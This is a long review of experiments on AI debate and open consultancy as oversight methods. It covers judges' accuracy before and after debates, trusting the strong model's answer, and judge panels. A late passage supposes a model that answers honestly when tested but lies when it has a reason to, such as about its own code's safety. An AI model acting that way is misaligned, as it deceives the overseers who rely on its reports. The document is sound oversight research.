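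Judges were also about as accurate after one round of debate as after three. Having the debaters write simultaneously rather than take turns made no significant difference, and choosing the best of four drafts brought no consistent benefit. In Irving and colleagues' theory, rebuttals allow a weak judge to settle hard questions, so it is discouraging that extra rounds didn't help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who also found no effect of extra turns, suggest that school mathematics may be too simple to need them. That explanation is less convincing for GPQA, whose questions are hard for experts in other fields, but the debaters themselves may have lacked the knowledge for those questions.

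Another difficulty is that debaters sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found this more common on datasets such as MMLU than on stories, where a debater can usually find some quotation that seems to support the wrong answer. Changing the prompts did not stop the concessions on datasets like MMLU.

Concessions make the judge's lack of improvement harder to explain. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the debaters' model correctly answered 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so a weaker judge who took a concession as a hint would usually have become more accurate.

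Finally, Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who can see the whole problem may answer from its own knowledge and disregard the debate. This could explain why Gemini 1.0 Pro did about as well with debate as without. It can't explain why Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, since a judge who ignored the transcript would have scored the same in both conditions. Those two judges must have changed some right answers to wrong ones, and may also have changed some wrong answers to right ones.

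## Asking the same judge before and after the debate

Kenton and colleagues' averages imply that Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro got some questions wrong after a debate that they would have got right alone, but not how many. Researchers can count these questions by having each judge pick an answer and state a confidence before reading the debate, then do both again afterward. The first answer serves as the baseline, so the study doesn't need a separate judge-alone group. A language model can instead answer the same question alone and after a debate in unconnected sessions. A person would remember the question, so asking before and after the debate is the practical way to get both answers from the same person.

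Let p be the share of judges who are right at first, k the share of wrong first answers that judges correct, and l the share of right first answers that they abandon. Then

uplift = (1 − p)k − pl

A judge who is mostly right before the debate has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to abandon. For example, judges who correct 40% of their mistakes and abandon 10% of their right answers gain 15 percentage points if they start at 50% accuracy, but lose 5 if they start at 90%.

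### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used this design with people who had strong opinions about the subject. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The 68 judges had to decide whether claims were true or false, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Experts had checked all 121 claims against journal articles.

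GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. It could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, and the judges had to rely on its account of those pages. Debate and consultancy each lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
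| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its final lead over consultancy was 10 points, but nearly 2 points of that gap existed before the judges had read any arguments.

The published percentages can also be used to calculate how often judges changed their minds. In 448 debates, judges corrected 74 wrong answers and abandoned 43 right ones. In 448 consultancies, they corrected 79 and abandoned 85. Judges corrected slightly more answers in consultancy, so debate did better only because they abandoned about half as many right ones. Judges abandoned a right answer in 71 of the 140 consultancies where the consultant argued against it.

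If all the sessions were independent, the 95% range for debate's uplift would be about 2 to 12 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because only 51 people judged the debates and many of them saw the same claims.

All 68 participants did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose those 51 people to judge debates because they had engaged most thoughtfully. Comparing judges with their own first answers removes any advantage from prior knowledge, but careful and practised readers may also get more out of a transcript. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may come from this selection.

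The researchers asked judges for their confidence before and after each debate or consultancy and calculated Brier scores, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, which is much worse than if they had always said 50%.

A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so it was presumably about 4 on climate. These figures compare the two protocols and don't measure how much debate improved on people's first answers about climate.

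### Ten technical topics

Carro and colleagues wanted questions on which people had weaker opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. No domain expert checked the statements. One pair is about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

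Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, who wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds. Nobody had a hidden text, so the gap between the model and the judge was one of capability. Both sides had to argue consistently with a broader position. In the supersonic example, the dishonest side had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, and its opponent could point to Concorde. This requirement may have made the lies easier to expose than if debaters could choose their own arguments.

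The researchers analysed 507 human judgements from five experiments, each from a different participant. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). The consultancy group, as mentioned earlier, slipped from 51.25% to 48.75%. The counts, again worked out from percentages, look much like those for COVID-19:

| Experiment | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
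|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Technical topics, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technical topics, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, a single consultant was about as good as a debate at correcting judges' wrong answers, but much more often led judges to abandon right ones. Yet on the technical topics, judges' confidence rose more with consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than with debate, from 58 to 68.

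The 16-point gain is probably too high an estimate of how much debate improves people's accuracy. Two of the other experiments put participants into group discussions, but first had each of them read a debate and answer alone, exactly as in the main experiment. Accuracy at that stage rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, and neither rise was significant after correction. When all three experiments are pooled, accuracy among the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a 95% range of about 5 to 16. This estimate is based on more than three times as many people as the 16-point figure.

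In the remaining experiment, participants read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They scored 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. This is possible, but the second score was not significantly above chance.

### What else could have changed the answers

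The starting score of 41.3% is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because about half the participants held a false belief about the general topic, which made the false specific statement more attractive to them. Carro and colleagues first asked participants about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept roughly equal numbers who got this right and wrong. In the main debate experiment, participants with the true belief started at 62% and those with the false one at 20%.

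The whole group's starting score thus depends partly on how many people of each kind the researchers kept, and a low start leaves more mistakes to correct. If judges with the debate group's k and l had started at 51.25%, as the consultancy group did, they would have gained 12 points from debate instead of 16. If the consultancy group had started at 41.3%, it would have gained 6 points instead of losing 2.5. Debate does better in both cases, but by 10 to 14 points rather than the 19 points that separate the two groups' actual changes.

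This problem is less likely to affect the COVID-19 study because its two groups of judges started at almost the same accuracy. It is also less likely to affect the pooled result on technical topics, since those 324 people started close to 50%.

People may also change their answers just because someone asks them again. If this drift is random, it should affect right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the number of people who abandoned right answers limits how large it can be. Only 4 of the 38 people who were right before the main debate changed their minds. If drift caused all 4 changes and was equally common among people who were wrong, it would explain about 6 of the 19 corrections. Its net effect would be about 2 more right answers among the 92 people, or about 2 of the 16 percentage points gained.

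Changes of answer needn't be random, though, because people might do better on a second attempt after having longer to think. The COVID-19 consultancies offer some evidence on this. In 225 of them, the consultant argued for the answer that the judge had already given, yet 31 judges switched to the other answer. They were more likely to switch if their first answer was wrong, and accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.3%. Reconsidering seems to have helped very little, although some of these judges may have been reacting to a weak argument rather than thinking afresh.

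The consultancy groups partly control for the effect of being asked twice. They answered the same questions before and after, and their accuracy didn't rise, so repetition alone is unlikely to produce a large gain. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the harm from that could hide a small benefit from reconsidering. On the technical topics, people also questioned the consultant live, whereas they read debates as finished transcripts. Neither study included a cleaner control in which people answered twice with only an unrelated text in between.

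Reluctance to give up a first answer would have the opposite effect. It would reduce both corrections and abandonments, and probably make debate look less helpful than it is. Still, 25% of people changed their minds after the main debate, and 42.5% did after a consultancy. Researchers could measure the effect of this reluctance by showing some judges the debate without asking for a first answer, then comparing their final scores with those of the other judges.

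### Model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. In the most informative condition, the models received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before | After | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
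| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Two other small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also became less accurate, though not significantly. Gemma 3 4B ended up below 50% accuracy, so it must have switched away from at least a third of its right answers.

The p-values for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 are slightly too low because each model's nearly 200 verdicts cover only 100 pairs of statements. Each model judged most pairs twice, with the speeches in a different order. GPT-5.2's gain is close enough to the usual significance threshold that correcting for this could make it non-significant.

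Much of the contrast with people may come from the starting scores. Across the three pooled experiments, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 16% of their right ones. At these rates, debate would help only judges who score below about 69% alone. A judge who started at 85% would lose 8 points, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

That doesn't make Claude Sonnet 4 a good judge. It abandoned 17 of 162 right answers, or 10%, and corrected only 5 of 28 wrong ones. People who start near 50% are mostly guessing and have little reason to keep an answer, whereas many of the right answers abandoned by a model with 85% accuracy are presumably not guesses. GPT-5.2 started from almost the same score and gained nearly 6 points from the same debates, so a high starting score doesn't rule out a benefit.

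Carro and colleagues relate their results to Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small models too weak to follow its arguments. Human judges fit this account less well, because they benefited from the debate even though Carro and colleagues presume that the gap between them and the debaters is the largest.

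They also tried to give models a starting accuracy near 50% by telling half of the judges to hold the true general belief and half the false one. Accuracy then rose significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.25% to 60.1%, and for GPT-4o, from 53.79% to 60.86%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.27% to 50.75%, as judges with the true belief improved from 91% to 93% and those with the false belief fell from 13% to 8%.

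These gains are hard to compare with the human ones. A model that scores 13% after such a prompt still has the facts, but it is following an instruction to answer as someone who believes something false. The prompt also includes an instruction to change that view if the debate gives strong reasons. The change in accuracy therefore depends on how each model balances the two instructions, as well as how well it judges arguments. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points on average for the three small models, whichever method the researchers used to instil beliefs.

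After the debates in the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o scored 78.5% when it played the part of the human participants, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role. These scores don't measure how much each judge improved, so the higher one doesn't show that debate helped GPT-4o more than it helped people. According to an appendix, another judge, Qwen2.5 7B, was only sometimes more accurate with a debate than alone. The unaided baseline matters even more for the climate claims, because 146 were true and 37 false, so a judge who always answered "true" would be right on 80% of them.

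### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both).

These gains of 19 points look larger than those of individual judges partly because they come from majority votes. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which raises scores above 50% and lowers scores below it. Individual scores of 48.5% and 58.6%, for example, become 47.8% and 62.8%, so a 10-point gain turns into a 15-point one. Voting still raises the final score, but it only helps when individual judges are right more than half the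 time.

After reading a debate, participants discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

No panel of models significantly improved on its judges' accuracy before the debate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give way, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven that mixed models and personas scored 61.3% before reading the debate, 58.3% after reading it, and 64.3% after discussion, so half of the gain from discussion only made up for the accuracy lost after reading the debate.

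## Accepting the strong model's direct answer

A judge can learn a lot from a debate and still be less accurate than the model that argued in it. Researchers check for this with the direct-answer baseline. They ask the strong model the question without assigning it a side, then compare its accuracy with the judge's accuracy after the debate. The model should have all the information it had as a debater, including any text hidden from the judge.

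Accepting the strong model's direct answer can be a much higher baseline than the judge's unaided score. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, they can improve on their own score just by always following its advice. It is then unclear why the people are involved at all, unless law or ethics requires it.

### People, a model, and people using the model

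Bowman and colleagues compared all three in 2022. Their participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with an AI assistant. One task used MMLU exam questions. The other used questions about QuALITY stories, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. On this task, participants had five minutes per question, while the assistant had the full text of the story.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
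|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

With the best prompt, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a separate model scored highest. This added about 8 points, so a study that prompts the strong model carelessly makes the baseline too easy to beat.

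People using the model beat even its best score by about 10 points on both tasks. Each human figure comes from four people who all answered the same 100 questions. Sampling error from the questions alone gives a 95% range of about 8 points either way, so the leads are probably real. However, the researchers excluded one participant from each task because, without help, that person scored far above the others and above the model. The researchers concede that this made it harder to see cases in which the model fails to help. The remaining participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

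Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and doubt that the participants were good at catching the model's mistakes. On MMLU, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This may be because they talked longer about harder questions, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

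A rough calculation supports this. If people guess among four options when they don't know the answer, a score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they gave those answers themselves and accepted the model's simple-prompt answers to the other 57%, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The actual score was 75.4%. The calculation optimistically assumes that people always recognize when they know an answer, and that the model does equally well on the questions they find hard. Still, it shows that people could have beaten the model by this much without evaluating any of its arguments. The advantage would shrink as models came to know nearly everything their users know.

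This explanation fits QuALITY less well. Participants there asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them, so they had an independent way to check its claims.

Most attempts to combine people and AI have been less successful. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that the combination performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.54 when the AI was the better one. A later reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned the right answers as they went along. Bowman and colleagues' participants also learned the answers this way, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the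 work.

### The case for letting the model choose

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger argues that trusting a model's choice can be safe if developers first train the model to convince a judge. The model's reward is the probability the judge assigns to the side the model chose, but the judge never decides a real question.

This works only if the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for a falsehood. Roger adds that it can work even if the difference is small and the judge is very erratic. Suppose a judge gives true answers an average score of 55% after hearing the case for them, and false answers 50%, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a debate, the judge picks whichever case seems stronger on that occasion, so it picks the true answer only about 57% of the time. A consultant that can't predict the random variation gets the most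 reward by arguing for the truth every time. If the consultant knows the answer, the final answer is always right.

Roger also thinks open consultancy makes better use of a model's reasoning. Some mathematical questions require a long calculation whose result nobody can guess. An open consultant can do the calculation and then argue for whatever it finds. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do it, because half the time the result will favour its opponent.

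A debate researcher replied that a model trained through debate would also choose its own answer, so open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the debater chooses. Roger accepted that using debate as a reward brings the same benefits. Another commenter objected that the erratic judge example assumes an argument is equally convincing whether or not an opponent answers it. Roger had already called this assumption unrealistic, and agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs. So they mostly disagree about when rebuttals start to matter, which only experiments can settle.

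Roger gave open consultancy a 70% chance of beating debate on QuALITY and a 50% chance on GPQA, assuming the consultant was trained. The experiments below leave out this training, so they don't test these predictions.

### Judges who can follow the strong model's choice

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate by reusing existing sessions, with the same tasks and judges as before. They first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly. For open consultancy, they selected the sessions in which Gemini had been assigned the answer it gave. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending that answer the "protagonist". The label doesn't change any verdicts, so open debate is about as accurate as assigned debate, but the researchers can use it to look separately at the questions Gemini got right and those it got wrong.

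Gemini correctly answered 88% of the questions about a text that it could read but judges could not, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges mostly accepted its answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

The first published accuracies for open consultancy were wrong. On tasks with nothing hidden, weak judges seemed to do no better with an open consultant than alone. When Roger pointed out that they would have scored higher by trusting the consultant, the researchers checked their code and found that they had selected consultancies using the weak judge's direct answer instead of Gemini's. Each weak judge had in effect heard a consultant argue for what the judge already believed, which probably explains why its accuracy hardly changed.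 After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as Gemini itself and more accurate than in open debate.

Debate caught more errors but still lost because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, an accurate model makes few errors to catch and gives many right answers that the judge can wrongly reject. The table applies that arithmetic to Gemini's three scores.

| Strong model's accuracy | Extra share of errors that debate must catch for each extra 1% of right answers it rejects |
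|---|---|
| 88% | 7.3% |
| 84% | 5.3% |
| 71% | 2.4% |

Suppose, for example, that judges in open consultancy accept 97% of the model's right answers and catch 10% of its errors, while judges in open debate accept 88% and catch 40%. These rates are invented because Kenton and colleagues show theirs only in charts. If the model answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly, the debate judges catch 48 more errors than the consultancy judges but also reject 76 more right answers, so their accuracy is lower, at 80% compared with 83%.

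### People who know that the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with people in 2025. They suspected that Bowman and colleagues' participants had benefited from knowing things the model didn't, so they chose questions about subjects where few participants would have that advantage: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told all participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, each of which had two options.

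In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat, much like a debate with one speech per side. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

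| Condition | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 55% | 73% (ten people, with online research) |
| Open consultancy | 69% | 74% |
| Open consultancy plus the intervention | 73% | 73% |
| Model's own answer | 75% | 75% |

No group of people beat the model. In the first study, participants together scored 71%, significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). According to the published counts, the model was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 in all, and people answered 72 of these correctly. To score 71% overall, they must have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers.

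Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In 40 others, people found contradictions in what it told them or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would help little against a model that lied consistently.

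Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). Kenton and colleagues had found the same with model judges, but in this study accuracy did not fall correspondingly when the model was right. This is the study's most encouraging result for debate, though it comes from an unplanned analysis. The planned tests showed no overall benefit from the arguments. People who read them did about as well as they would have by accepting the model's answer, while those who only chatted did significantly worse.

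The list of research questions in the second study did not help. In the first wave, participants who received it were 72% accurate, compared with 74% for those who didn't (p = 0.027). The quality of the questions may explain this, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead people in a useful direction.

Online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms one of the model's minor claims may take this as support for its conclusion. The second wave of participants showed the same pattern, although they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. At 20 minutes per question, both waves together did about 1,700 hours of research. They were slightly less accurate than if they had accepted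 every answer without reading it.

The same bias could affect debates. In real use, a judge will often know or guess which answer the strong model prefers, and may start out leaning towards it. Most debate experiments avoid this by assigning the sides without revealing the model's own answer.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. But neither of their experiments included a full debate with rebuttals, so the results don't show that debate would have failed.

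### When two strong models disagree

When two models answer the same question differently, a supervisor has to decide which one to trust. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 such cases from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept only questions that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly. Each model defended its own answer for five turns. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

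| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Less accurate model's own answer | 35.4% |
| More accurate model's own answer | 64.6% |

Judges who read the debate scored about 30 points higher than the judge alone, but 15 points lower than they would have by accepting the more accurate model's answer. The 30-point uplift overstates the benefit of the arguments because the unaided judge had to choose from the full list of options, while a judge reading the debate knew which two answers the strong models had given. One of the two was always right, so choosing between them at random would score 50%. The judges apparently gained nothing from the arguments beyond this narrowing of the options.

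When GPT-4o mini judged debates on GPQA, it scored about 4 points higher than the more accurate model in each of the two pairs. In the other ten combinations of judge, models and questions, debate scored lower than the more accurate model. The two leads could easily be due to chance, because they come from only 126 and 101 questions.

The 15-point deficit also applies only to questions on which the models disagree, since there is nothing to debate when they agree. If they disagreed on 30% of questions, settling the disagreements by debate would lower overall accuracy by less than 5 points compared with trusting the better model. Trusting the better model also requires knowing which one it is. That would have been easy in this study, where Claude and Kimi were more accurate than their partners on all three sets of questions, but it may not be easy on a new kind of task.

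Jiang and colleagues also tested their own alternative to debate, in which the two models look for the exact point they disagree on and may adopt each other's answer. Judges scored 62.1% with this method, much better than with debate but slightly below the more accurate model. As a judge, GPT-4o mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models came to agree. It was doing almost no checking, so this method is closer to trusting the two models than to supervising them.

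### What it means to lose to trust

Losing to the direct-answer baseline is a serious objection to debate for someone who wants correct answers from today's models, because most of these models answer exam questions as well as they can. A supervisor who uses a debate and a judge to replace an 84% accurate answer with an 80% accurate one has done extra work for a worse result. Comparing debate with the direct answer also guards against choosing a weak baseline that makes debate look better, as the 30-point uplift in Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows.

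However, a supervisor who accepts every answer detects none of the model's errors. Average accuracy treats a missed error and a rejected right answer as equally bad, which is reasonable if rejecting one answer means adopting the other, but less so if the supervisor can send rejected answers to an expert to check. In the invented example above, debate led to 48 more caught errors and 76 more false alarms. Debate would be the better choice if missing an error were more than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary check.

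A supervisor who trusts the strong model's answer also assumes the honesty that oversight is supposed to test. The 84% comes from questions with an answer key and a model with no apparent reason to lie. A model could answer those questions honestly and still lie when it had a reason to, such as when asked whether its own code was safe. If it lied on one question in a hundred, its accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, and a supervisor who relied on that figure would hardly notice. Debate gives another model an incentive to expose the lie, but it may not solve the problem, because that model might lie too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation assumes consultants who follow instructions and reason reliably.

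Plain trust, like the imaginary OpenTrust protocol described earlier, is useless as a training signal. Roger recognises this problem in open consultancy. If the judge learned that the consultant was nearly always right and began to trust it completely, the consultant would receive the maximum reward every time and training would stop. Roger therefore wants the judge to rate each argument as if the consultant had been assigned its side at random rather than choosing it.

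This gives the model a reason to be honest, which makes Roger's version a stronger rival to debate than simply trusting the model. But it can't correct a model that is sincerely mistaken, and Roger describes it as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its errors. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the model's own, except by luck. A judge who combines the model's knowledge with other evidence could do better. The clearest example of such judges is the QuALITY participants in Bowman and colleagues' study, who could check quotations against the story.

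The two sides of this argument partly measure different things. Overall accuracy shows whether a protocol is a good way to get answers now. Its value for oversight depends more on how often judges catch the strong model's errors and how often they reject its correct answers. Studies should report both rates, as Kenton and colleagues did, because a protocol can improve one of them while lowering overall accuracy. The debate researcher who replied to Roger suggests concentrating supervision on questions the model is likely to get wrong, where always agreeing with it is no longer a good strategy.

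## Judging a proposed answer with and without a critic

A developer training a model usually has one answer, written by the model, and has to decide whether to reward it. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published experiments that imitate this decision. A strong model solves a problem in its own way, and a weaker judge marks the solution correct or incorrect.

When the judge marks a proposed solution, the equivalent of the judge-alone baseline is an answer-only judge, who reads the problem and the solution but no argument. The judge's own solving rate is no substitute for this baseline. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved 12.5% of a set of puzzles but correctly marked 75.8% of a stronger model's solutions without a debate. After reading a debate, it marked 91.7% correctly. Debate therefore improved its marking by 16 points, and using its solving rate as the baseline would overstate the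 gain as 79 points.

A judge who marks a proposed solution as wrong has no other answer to choose, unlike a judge given two options. Better judging therefore makes the rewards more accurate but does not, by itself, make the answers more accurate.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues used two kinds of problem that a computer can grade. The code problems were 976 tasks from programming competitions, and a solution had to pass hidden tests. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the grid that continues the pattern, with every cell correct. The judge could see everything except the hidden tests and the official answers.

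| Task | Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves | Judge solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |

In open consultancy, the strong model defends its solution in two further speeches. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acts as a critic and writes a critique that agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons. The two copies then exchange two rounds of speeches before the judge decides.

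### How the score treats blind trust

The main measure is macro-F1. Let a be the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, b the number of wrong solutions that it rejects, and e the number of mistaken verdicts of either kind. Then

macro-F1 = ½ × [2a/(2a + e) + 2b/(2b + e)]

The first fraction measures how well the judge handles right solutions and the second how well it handles wrong ones.

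A judge that accepts every solution from Opus 4.6, which is right 60.5% of the time, has an accuracy of 60.5%. Per 100 solutions, it correctly accepts 60.5, correctly rejects none and makes 39.5 errors. Its F1 score is therefore 121/160.5, or 0.75, for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.38. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, and plain accuracy can reward that habit.

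In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge*, the team's forum post about the experiments, a debate researcher objected that the measure could unfairly favour debate. If half of all solutions are right and two judges mark them at random, a judge who accepts half of them scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% scores about 0.40, although neither can tell which solutions are right. Debate could therefore score higher just by making judges accept solutions less often.

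In reply, the team calculated how large this effect could be for the larger Qwen pair. The judge accepted 79% of solutions after a debate and 86% after a consultancy. Accepting solutions at random at those two rates would produce a macro-F1 difference of about 1 point, but the actual difference was 14 points.

They also recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing AI judges because it does not depend on how many of the test answers are right. A judge that accepts every solution always scores 50% on it, as it does in assigned consultancy. Debate still led consultancy by 13 to 14 points in the three pairs where macro-F1 had shown a gain, so the objection does not overturn the result.

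### Debate compared with the answer-only judge

Debate beat open consultancy by 14.0 points of macro-F1 in the Gemini pair, 15.7 in the Opus pair and 14.0 in the larger Qwen pair. Simpler instructions to the judge reduced the difference in the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. The differences in the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs were 1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was significant.

Like assigned consultancy, open consultancy could make a judge worse than no argument at all. Scores for the answer-only judge, from the forum post, settle whether that happened:

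| Strong model and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate minus answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.187 |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.152 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.010 |

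In the top three pairs, debate leads because it helps the judge, not because the baseline is harmful. The gains are much larger than those Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 on problems where nothing was hidden. The other two pairs gained almost nothing. For those two, the results rule out a debate lead over consultancy of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not a smaller one.

The plain accuracies follow the same pattern. The table also includes two methods that use no judge, which are accepting every solution and always accepting the critic's verdict. The last column comes from published counts of the critics' right and wrong verdicts.

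| Strong model and judge | Accept everything | Answer-only judge | Judge with debate | Accept the critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 62.5% | 75.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 60.5% | 63.0% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 73.7% | 78.3% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 67.7% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 74.9% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

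Every judge did better than blindly trusting the proposed answer, even without an argument, though Opus 4.5 did so by only 2.5 points. In the two-option experiments, judges often did worse than the strong model's direct answer. The strong models here made more mistakes, so judges had more to catch.

Elasky and colleagues emphasise that debate stops judges from accepting wrong solutions. They consider this the more important kind of mistake in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Compared with consultancy, debate did reduce wrong acceptances in all three successful pairs, by 7 to 10% of all solutions. Compared with the answer-only judge, the picture is more mixed:

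- Qwen3.5-35B wrongly accepted 17.0% of all solutions without a debate and 8.7% with one. Its wrong rejections fell only from 4.7% to 3.4%.
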